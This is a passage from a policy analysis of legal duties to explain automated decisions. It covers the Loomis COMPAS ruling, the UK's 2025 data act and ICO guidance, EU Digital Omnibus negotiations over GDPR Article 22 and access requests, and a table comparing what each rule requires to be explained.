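In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a six-year prison sentence that Eric Loomis received after a COMPAS report rated him as high-risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept the formula secret. The court reasoned that he could check the inputs, since the score was based on his own answers and his public criminal record.

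Instead of requiring disclosure of the formula, the court controlled how judges interpret the score. Any report that contains one must include written warnings that

- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors;
- the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether such scores rate minority offenders as too risky;
- nobody had completed a study to validate COMPAS on Wisconsin's population;
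- the tool was designed for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

A judge who reads the warnings should at least know that a high score is not a finding about the defendant. But the warnings do not help a judge decide how much to discount a particular score. If scores are too high for minority offenders, a judge needs to know by how much, and the secrecy described in the first warning makes that harder to find out.

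As Kentucky showed, a judge who is required to give independent reasons can write a complete and sincere justification without knowing that the score influenced the sentence. Checking the inputs protects defendants more reliably, since mistyped answers have sometimes decided bail cases, according to Rudin. But the defendant still cannot work out how much a corrected answer would change the score.

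### Britain after the 2025 Act

The UK kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, including the duty to provide meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now generally make them, even when the effects are significant, although strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them give their views, get human intervention and contest the result.

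The Act therefore makes what happens after a decision more important. Someone who can no longer object to being subject to an automated decision needs a good explanation to contest the outcome, but the Act does not specify whether that explanation should cover the model, its use or the data.

The ICO's guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute, is not binding but is much more detailed. It describes six kinds of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people. The rationale includes the model's logic and, where staff take part, their reasons for acting on the output. The explanations of fairness and safety are closer to what Kroll and others want, because they cover what the organisation did to check that the system treats people fairly and works reliably. Organisations can choose which of the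 six to emphasise, which makes the guidance adaptable but also lets a bank concentrate on whatever is easiest to write.

### Changes under negotiation in Brussels

The EU may also loosen its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital law. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

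EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. That would not reduce the right to an explanation under the GDPR, and might extend it to more decisions. But people would have to rely on explanation and appeal after a decision for protection that the restriction now gives them beforehand.

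Member states resisted part of the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, explains that the text keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A recital still accepts the Commission's point about contracts, so a bank could automate a loan decision even if its officers could make it, as long as the bank offers the usual safeguards.

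The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes its main points on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention automated decisions. The position is not law, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposal has already attracted more than 1,000 amendments. Article 22 could therefore still change.

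A less prominent change, to access requests, could matter more for explanations, because people use these requests to obtain information about automated decisions under Article 15. EDRi objects that the Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for a request if its purpose is not exclusively data protection. A refused borrower usually wants the explanation to get the loan or bring a claim, so a lender might treat the request as improper. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, is more protective because the organisation would have to show that the person had an abusive intention. According to KIberblick, the October position would still make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests.

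### Which rule covers what

The table sorts the rules by the object they require someone to explain. A dash means that the rule has no clear requirement.

| Rule | Model | Interpretation of the output | Inputs | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Procedure and principles actually applied | – (but heavy reliance on a score can trigger the duty) | The person's own data | Affected person |
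| AI Act, Article 10 | – | – | Training data, including bias and gaps | Provider and regulators |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Performance and limits | How to read and override the output | Requirements for input data | Deployer and its staff |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | The system's role | – (BEUC would include them) | Affected person |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Logic and risks | Effects on the decision | – | Borrower |
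| Regulation B | Principal factors | Factors an officer considered | – | Refused applicant |
| French rule of 2016 | Parameters, weights and operations | The algorithm's contribution | Case data and their sources | Affected person |
| *Loomis* | – | Warnings and independent reasons | The defendant may check their answers | Judge |
| UK guidance (not binding) | Rationale | Staff's reasons | Case data and training data | Affected person |

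None of the binding rules requires telling affected people how others with the same output were treated. That comparison revealed the differences between judges in Kentucky and between Black and white defendants in Virginia. The Vienna court's list of other people's scores came closest, but it would have shown only how the firm scored them, not how phone companies then treated them.

Affected people rarely see the training data either. Under the AI Act, only the provider has to examine a choice of label like the one that caused the hospital algorithm's errors, and affected people have to rely on a regulator to check whether the provider did so properly.

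Several rules require explanations to be accurate, but none specifies how to test their accuracy. Most also don't require the decision to be justified. A bank has to disclose that a recent move counted against an applicant, but it seldom has to defend counting it. The applicant may be able to force the bank to give its reasons, but only by contesting the decision.

A law that covers only AI can miss harmful systems that don't use it. Robodebt applied rules that officials had written themselves, and the AI Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover such systems. The French rule covers algorithms of any kind, so a welfare office would have to disclose the operations behind a person's debt on request. In Robodebt's case, these included dividing a year's income by 26.
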